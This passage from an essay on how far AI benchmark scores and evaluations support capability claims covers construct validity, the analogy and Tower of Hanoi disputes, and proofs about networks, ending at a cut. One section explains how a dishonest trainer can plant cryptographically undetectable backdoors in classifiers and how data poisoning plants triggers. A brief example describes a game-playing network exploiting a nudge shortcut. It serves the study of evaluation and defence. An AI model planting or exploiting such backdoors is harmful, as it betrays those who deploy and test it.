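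Discriminant validity means that a measure does not track some other construct instead. Coston's example is a depression questionnaire that actually measures anxiety. The two conditions often occur together, so depressed patients would tend to get high scores and the questionnaire would seem to work, but some patients would get the wrong treatment.

### From a score to a capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument. They write the step from a score to a conclusion as

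M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference. Their procedure is to state the inference exactly, list the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They describe five inferences that evaluators often make.

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
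|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do about as well on new questions from the same source | The test data are independent of the model, come from independent draws on one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other benchmarks for the task | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and results on one metric are informative about results on others |
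| Conceptualization | It would do about as well on the task itself | The questions capture the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success at it |
| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and they include the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

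The sampling view covers the first row. An evaluator who moves further down the table usually also needs the conditions in the rows above.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort web photographs into 1,000 classes. The reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. On other new collections, performance also dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable.

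The scoring had problems too. A program succeeded if the official label was among its five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model would misclassify pictures in general.

Their other case is a claim that something cannot be done. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, research teams submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds and their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores ranged from 0.23 for material hardship to 0.03 for losing a job. The low scores could mean that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or they could reflect the data, which covered only 4,242 families but recorded 12,942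 features of each, a difficult combination to learn from. Later interviews also found relevant facts that the survey had missed. For example, one child with better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor.

For capabilities of language models such as legal reasoning, they add two conditions. There must be a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to other capabilities, and the test must sample the behaviour that the theory connects with that capability. They concede that decades of work on human cognition show how hard these conditions are to meet.

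Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, reply in effect that evaluators already use such theories without stating them. Anyone who reports an average score relies on classical test theory, in which

observed score = true score + error,

and the errors average out to zero. That is fairly plausible for tired or distracted students. But models also react to wording in systematic ways, so Jo and Wilson add a term for the wording of each question. Its effect would cancel out over all the natural ways of asking a question, but most benchmarks use only one, and the same few people usually write all the questions. If their style confuses a model, a longer test in that style will give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

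Item response theory, which includes the mixed models that NIST tried, estimates an ability from the difficulty of the questions a model gets right. Other theories divide ability into skills. For example, the question "3 + 4 − 1" needs both addition and subtraction. In some of these theories, one skill can depend on another.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers from seven open models on eight tasks. One model was as accurate at detecting sarcasm as at judging whether any word in a list belonged to a category, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. The models tended to do badly at recommending films. Under a theory that linked this task to social reasoning, the failures were due to poor social reasoning. Under another theory, which included world knowledge as a separate skill, weak world knowledge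 explained much of the failure, and the estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher. Because the answers were the same, a report that a model "lacks social reasoning" would partly reflect the choice of theory.

Jo and Wilson therefore ask evaluators to fill in a card stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they averaged over, and whether the conclusion survives under other theories. They also discuss the objection that a benchmark only needs to predict how well a model will work in use, whatever hidden skills it may have. A company that uses a model for one stable task can reasonably take this view and test the model on that task. Evaluators need a theory when they make claims about untested tasks, which is usually why they talk about a capability.

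### Checking what a score tracks

Convergent and discriminant validity give evaluators a way to test such theories with data. In the simplest model that Kearns uses, each benchmark score is a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error of its own:

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a model's scores, f its hidden abilities, L the weights and e the errors. Two mathematics benchmarks should both have large weights on the same ability, and a history quiz should have a small weight on it.

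Model size makes this hard to check. Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so a mathematics score may correlate with a history score even if the two tests have nothing else in common. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, vocabulary goes up with shoe size because both increase as children get older.

Kearns's thesis analyses 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after correcting for the number of parameters. An ordinary factor analysis, which estimates L and f from the scores, found one general factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had called a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns thinks it is mostly a proxy for model size and proposes a model in which size influences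 the hidden abilities and each ability affects scores along an S-shaped curve. In that model, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%.

The evidence that the general factor only reflects size is weaker than Kearns suggests. Size explained only 47% of the variation in the factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was corrected for. This suggests that the curve split the general factor into several, rather than the correction for size. The moderate correlations that remained after the correction could reflect something else that improves many skills at once, such as better training data.

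Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method and 3.56 for model size alone. The advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis shows how to look for separate capabilities in benchmark scores, but it has not yet shown that the ones it found predict scores better than the rival method does.

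Coston's procedure is a more direct test of discriminant validity. It checks whether an algorithm predicts something it should not, such as race, as accurately as it predicts what its users want it to predict. It applies to algorithms that output the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Her main example is an algorithm that predicts success in law school from an admissions test and earlier grades. Nobody can observe "success" directly, so she uses three acceptable stand-ins: first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The procedure for race goes as follows.

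1. Set aside some of the data and use it to convert the algorithm's score into a probability for each of the four outcomes separately. This step, called calibration, finds how much the score reveals about each outcome.
2. For every remaining student, calculate the loss on each outcome, for instance the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Rank the student's four losses from 1 (best predicted) to 4 (worst predicted), and note the rank of race.
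4. Average the rank of race over all students. If the outcomes were interchangeable, the average would be about 2.5.
5. Shuffle the four losses at random within each student, recalculate the average, and repeat many times.
6. If a shuffled average is as high as the real one no more than 5% of the time, the algorithm passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. An evaluator who tests several algorithms or several forbidden outcomes has to use a stricter limit.

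Coston presents this as a severe test in Mayo's sense because it starts by assuming the flaw, which is that the algorithm predicts race as well as it predicts success. An algorithm with that flaw should have at most a 5% chance of passing, so a pass has a severity of at least 0.95 against the flaw. A table of correlations has no such error rate, so it is much harder to judge how strongly a reassuring result counts against the flaw.

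The law-school algorithm passed for gender, the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students, but not for race, the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Another version, trained specifically to hide race, did not pass either.

But there is a problem with the result for race, because 93% of students in these data are white, which makes race easy to predict. If a score had no connection to race or grades, calibration would turn it into a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades for everyone. The average loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so even a useless score would seem to predict race better.

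Other evidence indicates that the algorithm tracks race. A randomly chosen white student had an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-white student, while a randomly chosen student with high first-year grades had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one with low grades. These figures do not depend on how common each group is. The procedure could probably be repaired by comparing each loss with the loss from giving everybody the same probability. As it stands, the procedure is a severe test for a flaw defined in terms of losses, which is not quite the flaw an admissions office would worry about.

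Coston also tested COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. She asked whether it predicts re-arrest within two years better than it predicts being under 25 or being Black. Both results were inconclusive. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025. The limit was that low because she was testing two forbidden outcomes, and the score would have passed if she had tested race alone.

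### Competence, slips and shortcuts

Even a test with the right content can mislead about an individual model. A child who misunderstands a question may have the competence but not show it, while a model that matches cue words can perform well without the competence. One theory that Jo and Wilson describe assigns a probability to each case. The slip probability s is the chance that someone with all the necessary skills answers wrongly, and the guess probability g is the chance that someone without them answers correctly, by luck or by a shortcut.

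These two numbers determine how strong the evidence from an answer is. A correct answer is (1 − s)/g times as probable if the model has the skills as if it lacks them. A wrong answer is (1 − g)/s times as probable if the model lacks the skills as if it has them. The table gives invented examples. A ratio of 1 means the answer is no evidence either way.

| Question | s | g | Correct answer favours skill by | Wrong answer counts against skill by |
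|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear question with four options | 0.05 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 15 |
| Same question, with a shortcut that works 90% of the time | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Long answer that an output limit cuts off half the time | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 2 |
| Question with no correct answer | 1 | 0 | (never happens) | 1 |

An enthusiast can call every failure a slip and a sceptic can call every success a shortcut, so both can keep their opinions whatever the results. Popper complained of a similar pattern in Freudian psychology. Two disputes about language models show how altering a task can help, and why the altered task needs its own controls.

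### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, solved several kinds of analogy problem about as well as people or better. Some of the problems used strings of letters. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what does "i j k l" become? The answer is "i j k m", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

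Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar strings in its training data. In *Response* (2023), they gave people and GPT-3 problems with an invented alphabet. For example, if the alphabet begins x, q, m, b, t and "x q m" becomes "x q b", then "q m b" becomes "q m t". They also changed the step from one letter to two. They argued that a model with a general ability to reason by analogy should do about equally well in any alphabet. They used the human results to check that the new problems were fair, not as a standard for GPT-3 to beat.

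Lewis and Mitchell extended this work in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols. For the simplest type of problem, they collected 2,140 answers from GPT models and 1,876 from people. The models did worse in the unfamiliar alphabets, as they had for Hodel and West. To check that the models hadn't just misunderstood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter comes before or after a given one. The models usually answered correctly, so they seemed able to follow the new order.

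Webb and his co-authors replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new problems also require counting. The sequence "k l m" is common in English text, but finding the letter after b in a shuffled alphabet requires working out where b is. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which can do the counting, it solved the altered problems at a roughly human level. Without code, it did significantly worse, with results similar to what the critics had found.

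The reply is good evidence for the existence claim that GPT-4 could find the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet, since the code can count to the right letter only after the model has worked out what to look for. It does not support the robustness claim that GPT-4 by itself solves such analogies in any alphabet. Letting a model run code is a form of elicitation, and the result is about the model together with the tool.

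It is less clear whether counting explains all of the failures. The models could usually find the next letter when Lewis and Mitchell asked for it, but a full problem may require several such steps. One could measure how often a model gets a single step right and calculate how well it should do if nothing else goes wrong. If it finds the correct letter 90% of the time and a problem takes four independent steps, it should solve 0.9^4 ≈ 66% of the problems. A score of 65% would fit the counting explanation, but 20% would be too low. As another control, one could print each letter's position beside it, which makes counting easier without giving the model code to run.

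### Long puzzles and the collapse of accuracy

The second dispute concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested them on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

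The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested other reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini. For each puzzle size, they collected 25 answers of up to 64,000 tokens from each model and checked every move with a simulator.

The ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models on small puzzles but worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the sharp decline on the Tower of Hanoi starts at about eight disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

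If a model fails all 25 attempts, the claim that it solves fewer than 11.3% of such puzzles, in that format and with that limit, has a severity of 0.95. Drawing a conclusion about general problem-solving requires ruling out other reasons for failure. Lawsen (2025) proposed several in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus.

The clearest problem is that some puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study included such puzzles and marked every model wrong on them. This corresponds to the last row of the table of slips and guesses, and those failures are no evidence about what the models can do. The instructions for the blocks puzzle may also have misled the models, because they asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, while the simulator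 accepted any valid one.

Lawsen's argument about output length is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 12 disks would fit within 64,000 tokens and one for 13 would not. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the whole position after every move, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and acknowledged that accuracy collapses well before the real limit. Lawsen now argues that models choose to stop early. In someone else's replication, a model did stop partway, and its output gave avoiding an overly long answer as the reason. This shows that early stopping sometimes happens, but not how often it caused the failures in the Apple study.

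Small slips could also produce a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, and one wrong move ruins the solution.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |

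A model that chooses the right move 99% of the time would solve most five-disk puzzles and fail nearly every eight-disk puzzle, even if it were equally good at choosing each move in both. Lawsen mentions this kind of calculation but objects that it assumes models cannot notice and adapt to their own limits. The calculation also does not explain why the chains of reasoning get shorter.

Still, models do make such errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes an attempt at the seven-disk puzzle by Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning mode. It made an illegal move at step 23 of 127, made more after that, and reported at step 63 that it had finished. The failure was not caused by running out of space or by shortening the answer to save space.

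Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, which tested whether they knew the method without making them list all 32,767 moves, far too many to write out. Claude Opus 4, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The result shows that they could produce a correct method, and asking for a program made slips less likely. But it also made recall more likely, and the models may have remembered the program because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

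Shojaee and colleagues also report that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help, which they regard as a further sign of weak reasoning. It may be better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, since a model that only lacked the method should have improved once it had one. Following a known procedure for a thousand steps is also a capability, and an important one for anyone who wants a model to process a long list of payments. The study gives fairly good evidence that these models could not do this reliably in plain text, but much weaker evidence that they could not plan.

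### Controls for the rival explanations

Each explanation in these disputes predicts a different result if the evaluator changes one thing about the test. The table lists some controls that would help tell the explanations apart.

| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long | Ask for the moves in short instalments | Accuracy recovers even with many disks |
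| The model loses track of the position | Show the current position before every move | Accuracy recovers, and by more than with instalments alone |
| The instructions are unclear | Ask for "any valid solution" and for "the shortest solution" in separate trials | Accuracy differs between the two wordings |
| The puzzle has no solution | Run a search program on it first | The program exhausts the possibilities |
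| The model remembers a standard program | Allow moves only between neighbouring pegs, and ask for a new program | The model writes the usual program, which breaks the new rule |
| The model lacks the method | Start from an unusual position a few moves from the end | It fails even though the answer is short |

For example, an evaluator could choose random points in the ten-disk solution, show the model the position at each, and ask for the next 20 moves. A model that is right on 99% of moves would succeed in about 82% of these trials but would complete the whole puzzle only about three times in 100,000. A model with no method for finding the next move would fail at both. The evaluator should write down these predictions before running the control, so that nobody can decide afterwards which failures were slips.

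The controls matter less to a user who needs all 1,023 moves in one answer, since the cause of a failure makes no difference to that user. They matter to anyone predicting how a model will do on a different problem, because a model that only loses its place may work well with a notepad, while one that lacks the method will not.

The models in both disputes date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show what models released in 2026 can do. Repeating the puzzle tests with these controls would take fairly little effort, since a program can generate the positions and check every move.

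## The case for proofs and evidence from inside the model

A control can only test an explanation that someone has already thought of. An evaluator who ran every control for the puzzles would still have seen the model's outputs on only finitely many inputs, and the model could behave differently on any other. On the fifth view of capability claims, therefore, no set of observed outputs can justify a claim about all inputs, however well chosen the set is. A robustness claim needs a proof, or enough knowledge of the mechanism to explain why the model must behave the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Dijkstra asked programmers for the same kind of justification. Programmers could read their own programs, and supporters of this view hope to learn something comparable from a network's parameters.

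### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography provides the best formal support for this view. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data but contains a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, and be sure the classifier will approve it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

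"Undetectable" means that a tester can do practically no better than guess whether a classifier was trained honestly or dishonestly. The theorems cover tests whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which includes every test anyone could run on a large model. The theorems differ in what the tester can see.

| What the tester can see | Which classifiers | What the proof assumes |
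|---|---|---|
| The output for any input the tester tries | Any | Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse |
| All the parameters and the training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, or about hidden clusters in random networks, are too hard to solve |

Most cryptographers accept the first assumption, since digital signatures depend on it. The grid problems underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

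A test that gives a false alarm for 5% of honest classifiers will also give an alarm for about 5% of the backdoored ones, so a pass supports the claim "this classifier has no backdoor" with a severity of only about 0.05. Trying a million more inputs would not help. The result is stronger for a tester who can only try inputs, because without the key it is practically impossible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

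The theorems don't undermine rate claims. Inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or a simple accuracy test would reveal them. The bank can still learn how often the classifier is right about ordinary customers, but not how it treats an application that someone has altered with the key.

The result about trying inputs is a good argument for looking inside a model, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the parameters. The result about parameters shows that looking inside can also fail, and it limits what proofs can do. A program that certifies networks as robust and never certifies a fragile one must reject every backdoored network. If it runs quickly and has access only to the finished network, it cannot distinguish backdoored networks from honestly trained robust ones, so it must reject nearly all of the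 robust ones too.

The bank could instead ask for proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. In the constructions that a tester cannot detect even with the parameters, the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so the bank would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take much more work than the training, and that they do not help a bank that also relies on the company's expertise.

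These theorems assume a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces backdoors. The networks in the second row of the table are also far simpler than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some networks with many layers, and to testers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be random and fixed, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, but nobody can feasibly find them. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the pairs, but would learn almost nothing from them about whether the trainer was honest.

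Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions. Someone without the key can find adversarial examples at least as strong as the ones the key provides. An adversarial search could therefore show that the network is fragile, but not that anyone had planted a backdoor in it.

Attackers often have less control than the company in the story. They may only be able to poison the training data by adding wrongly labelled examples, which is the usual method in research on backdoors in language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection. Training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises the trigger, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can train a recogniser the same way. If the trigger follows a rule that is too hard to learn, the attacker's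 own training will fail. In experiments on language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found that the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has none.

### A guarantee around one picture

Another response is to change the classifier so that a proof becomes possible. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how much change the resulting label can withstand. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the picture, pA the probability of the most common label under that noise, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed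 classifier gives the same label after any change to the picture shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

A change of length 1 can move one number in the picture from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 numbers by about 3% of their range. The simplified panda attack, which changed all 150,528 numbers by 1/255, has a length of about 1.52, so this certificate would not cover it.

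The proof covers infinitely many changes because it is based on the worst possible classifier. Suppose 99% of the noisy copies get the label "panda". A change of length d moves the whole cloud of copies by d. The classifier that loses the most "panda" labels has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move, 2.33 standard deviations from the cloud's original centre. After the move, the centre is 2.33 − d/σ standard deviations from the boundary, and "panda" keeps its majority while this distance is positive. With σ = 0.5, this again gives d < 2.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. Every other classifier that starts with 99% "panda" labels keeps at least as many after the move, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network.

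It therefore holds even if the network has a backdoor, as long as the trigger is a change smaller than R. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence and warn that a trainer who knows how much noise the user will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate rests on sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious estimate of pA, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the zero-failure bound shows only that the other labels have a combined probability below about 0.007%. This limits R to about 3.8σ, and doubling R without increasing the noise would take more than 400 trillion copies. But sampling works better here than in most evaluations because the tester generates the noise, so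 the draws are independent and come from the right distribution.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered ones. At a radius of 2, the best certified share was 19%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. They tried 500 pictures, so the 49% is an estimate with a standard error of about two percentage points. The guarantee applies only to the network combined with the noise, and the original network is as fragile as before. Changes that people would consider minor can also fall far outside the radius. For example, a sticker that covers 1,000 points of a picture can easily change the picture by a distance of 20.

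### Proofs from a known mechanism

Smoothing treats the network as a black box. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to base proofs on how a network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its parameters and internal activity. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to give the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could also measure the true accuracy by trying all of them.

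The networks give each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so the largest number dominates, and then they copy the number with the most weight. Knowing this, Gross and colleagues could prove that a network that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers in each, must also be right on a related sequence with four. Dijkstra wanted this kind of argument. Proofs that used more of the mechanism took less computing but gave weaker guarantees.

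| Method of proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism to skip most of those too | 2 million | 70.2% |

An input counts as an error whenever the proof cannot show that the network gets it right. The second method therefore allows for nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks make. Sampling is better for finding only the average accuracy. With eight errors in 10,000 random sequences, the claim that the error rate is below 0.15% has a severity of 0.96. The proof adds a guarantee for each input counted as correct, including those nobody has tried.

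Small errors will make proofs about larger networks harder. A description of a mechanism is always slightly off, and a proof must allow for the errors combining in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of a network's matrices separately, each simplification was nearly right, but the combined worst-case error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In reality, the errors mostly did not accumulate. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for this, which would be a serious obstacle in a network with a hundred layers.

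Progress since then has been modest. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports useful proofs for small networks that do clock arithmetic and related operations. Its own approach, which starts from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler parts, has not yet produced a formal proof. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but covers only one narrow behaviour, closing a quotation mark. The researchers could not find a verifiable mechanism in the existing model, so they replaced some of its parts with short programs. They then verified a circuit of three connections on 1,280 prompts, few enough to run one by one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes both compact proofs and a newer method for finding circuits with provable guarantees as limited to small models.

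One could also give up certainty and, as Gross and colleagues suggest, estimate what typically happens instead of the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks, calculating their average loss from the parameters without running any inputs. The method needs much less computing than random sampling and might eventually help with failures too rare to sample. So far, it works for untrained networks with random parameters.

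### A classifier that found horses by reading a tag

Evidence from inside a model can be valuable even without a proof. The standard example is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read subtle expressions on his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

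Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same problem in an older type of photograph classifier, not a neural network. It did very well on the test photographs, including those of horses. They used a method that divides the classifier's score for "horse" among the points of the picture, so that the shares add up to the score, and displays the result as a heat map. For some pictures, the hottest area was the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 pictures.

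The test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags, so a high score on them had almost no severity against the possibility that the classifier was recognising the tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the classifier's prediction of "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

A neural network trained on the same task passed this check. Its heat maps centred on the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The software padded each picture to make it square, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue like the sky. People who looked through the heat maps missed this shortcut, which was found only when a program sorted the maps into groups. In a third case, a network that was better than people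 at a pinball video game ignored the flippers. It scored endlessly by nudging the table, which would soon end the game on a real machine.

In each case, evidence from inside the model suggested an explanation that nobody had listed, and changing the input or watching the game confirmed it. The most practical argument for looking inside a model is probably that heat maps and similar tools can add alternative explanations to an evaluator's list before the model fails in use.

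### Claims that no proof can cover

A proof also needs a formal specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct, such as "the largest of four numbers" or "the label stays the same within this radius". Gross and colleagues say their template can cover any aspect of performance that has such a specification, but nobody has one for "can reason".

An evaluator could instead use a benchmark with an answer key and prove something about the model's score on it. The proof would remove sampling error but leave open the question of construct validity. For example, a correct proof that the cue-word model scores 95% on its word problems would not show that it can reason about quantities.

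Knowledge of the mechanism seems more promising here. If researchers could show that a model represents the quantities in a problem and combines them, that would be direct evidence against the cue-word explanation. But they would first have to establish that description of the mechanism, which can be wrong like any other claim.

### Finding mechanisms that aren't there

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.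 In one demonstration, a simple program could partly predict whether a film review was positive from the internal activity of a randomised language model. The activity carried some information about the words in the review, but the model had no mechanism for judging sentiment.

As a remedy, it recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. Suppose a method finds a "sentiment mechanism" in a trained model, and the effect is stronger than in any of 20 randomised copies. If the trained model were no different from the copies, it would show the strongest effect only once in 21 times, so the claim that training made a difference has a severity of about 0.95. This is a severe test of one alternative, that training made no difference, but it does not show that the description of the mechanism is right.

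Other explanations may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation of certain types. Many different parts of it could do the whole task without error, and each part allowed several interpretations. In the field's strictest test, researchers alter a step of a proposed algorithm and the matching activity in the network, then check that the outputs still agree. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, so it had no severity for deciding between them.

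One response is that an explanation only has to be useful, not unique. This is reasonable for the network that Méloux and colleagues studied, since it has only four possible inputs and every explanation that fits gives the same answers. For a language model, two explanations that fit all the tested prompts may give different answers for untested prompts, which a robustness claim depends on.

Several proposals from 2026 try to make tests of interpretations more severe. A common experiment alters the internal activity that supposedly carries some piece of information, such as a hint in the prompt, and measures how much the model's output changes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) objects that part of the change may have nothing to do with that information, and proposes subtracting the effect of a matched control:

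specific effect = effect of the targeted change − effect of a matched change that does not carry the information.

For example, if the targeted change alters 30% of answers and a control of the same size in the same place alters 25%, only the difference of five percentage points supports the claim, because a 30% effect would have been likely even if the claim were false.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses sampling error in measurements of how well an explanation matches a network. Researchers often report a single figure for this, although they may have watched the results come in and decided when to stop. Asiaee's method requires them to state which inputs and interventions the figure refers to, and gives error limits that remain valid if they stop early. Applied to GPT-2 Small, it confirmed some close matches but found that some apparent differences between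 methods lacked statistical support.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) holds that claims about a network's mechanism must be open to refutation, and that many current claims do not meet this standard. Researchers can check a method more directly on a network built with a known mechanism. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* considers such networks the clearest source of correct answers. Evaluators can check a behavioural test similarly, by planting a failure in a model and seeing whether the test detects it.

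## Measuring a test's power by planting known failures

The first dispute is whether anyone can measure severity when nobody can list the ways a claim might be false. The binomial formula covers claims about rates, but no formula gives the probability that a test would have exposed a hidden flaw. A tester can instead measure that probability by planting failures in a model and counting how many the test finds. A publisher can check a proofreader the same way, by adding 20 misspellings to a manuscript and counting how many the proofreader marks.

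### Mutation testing

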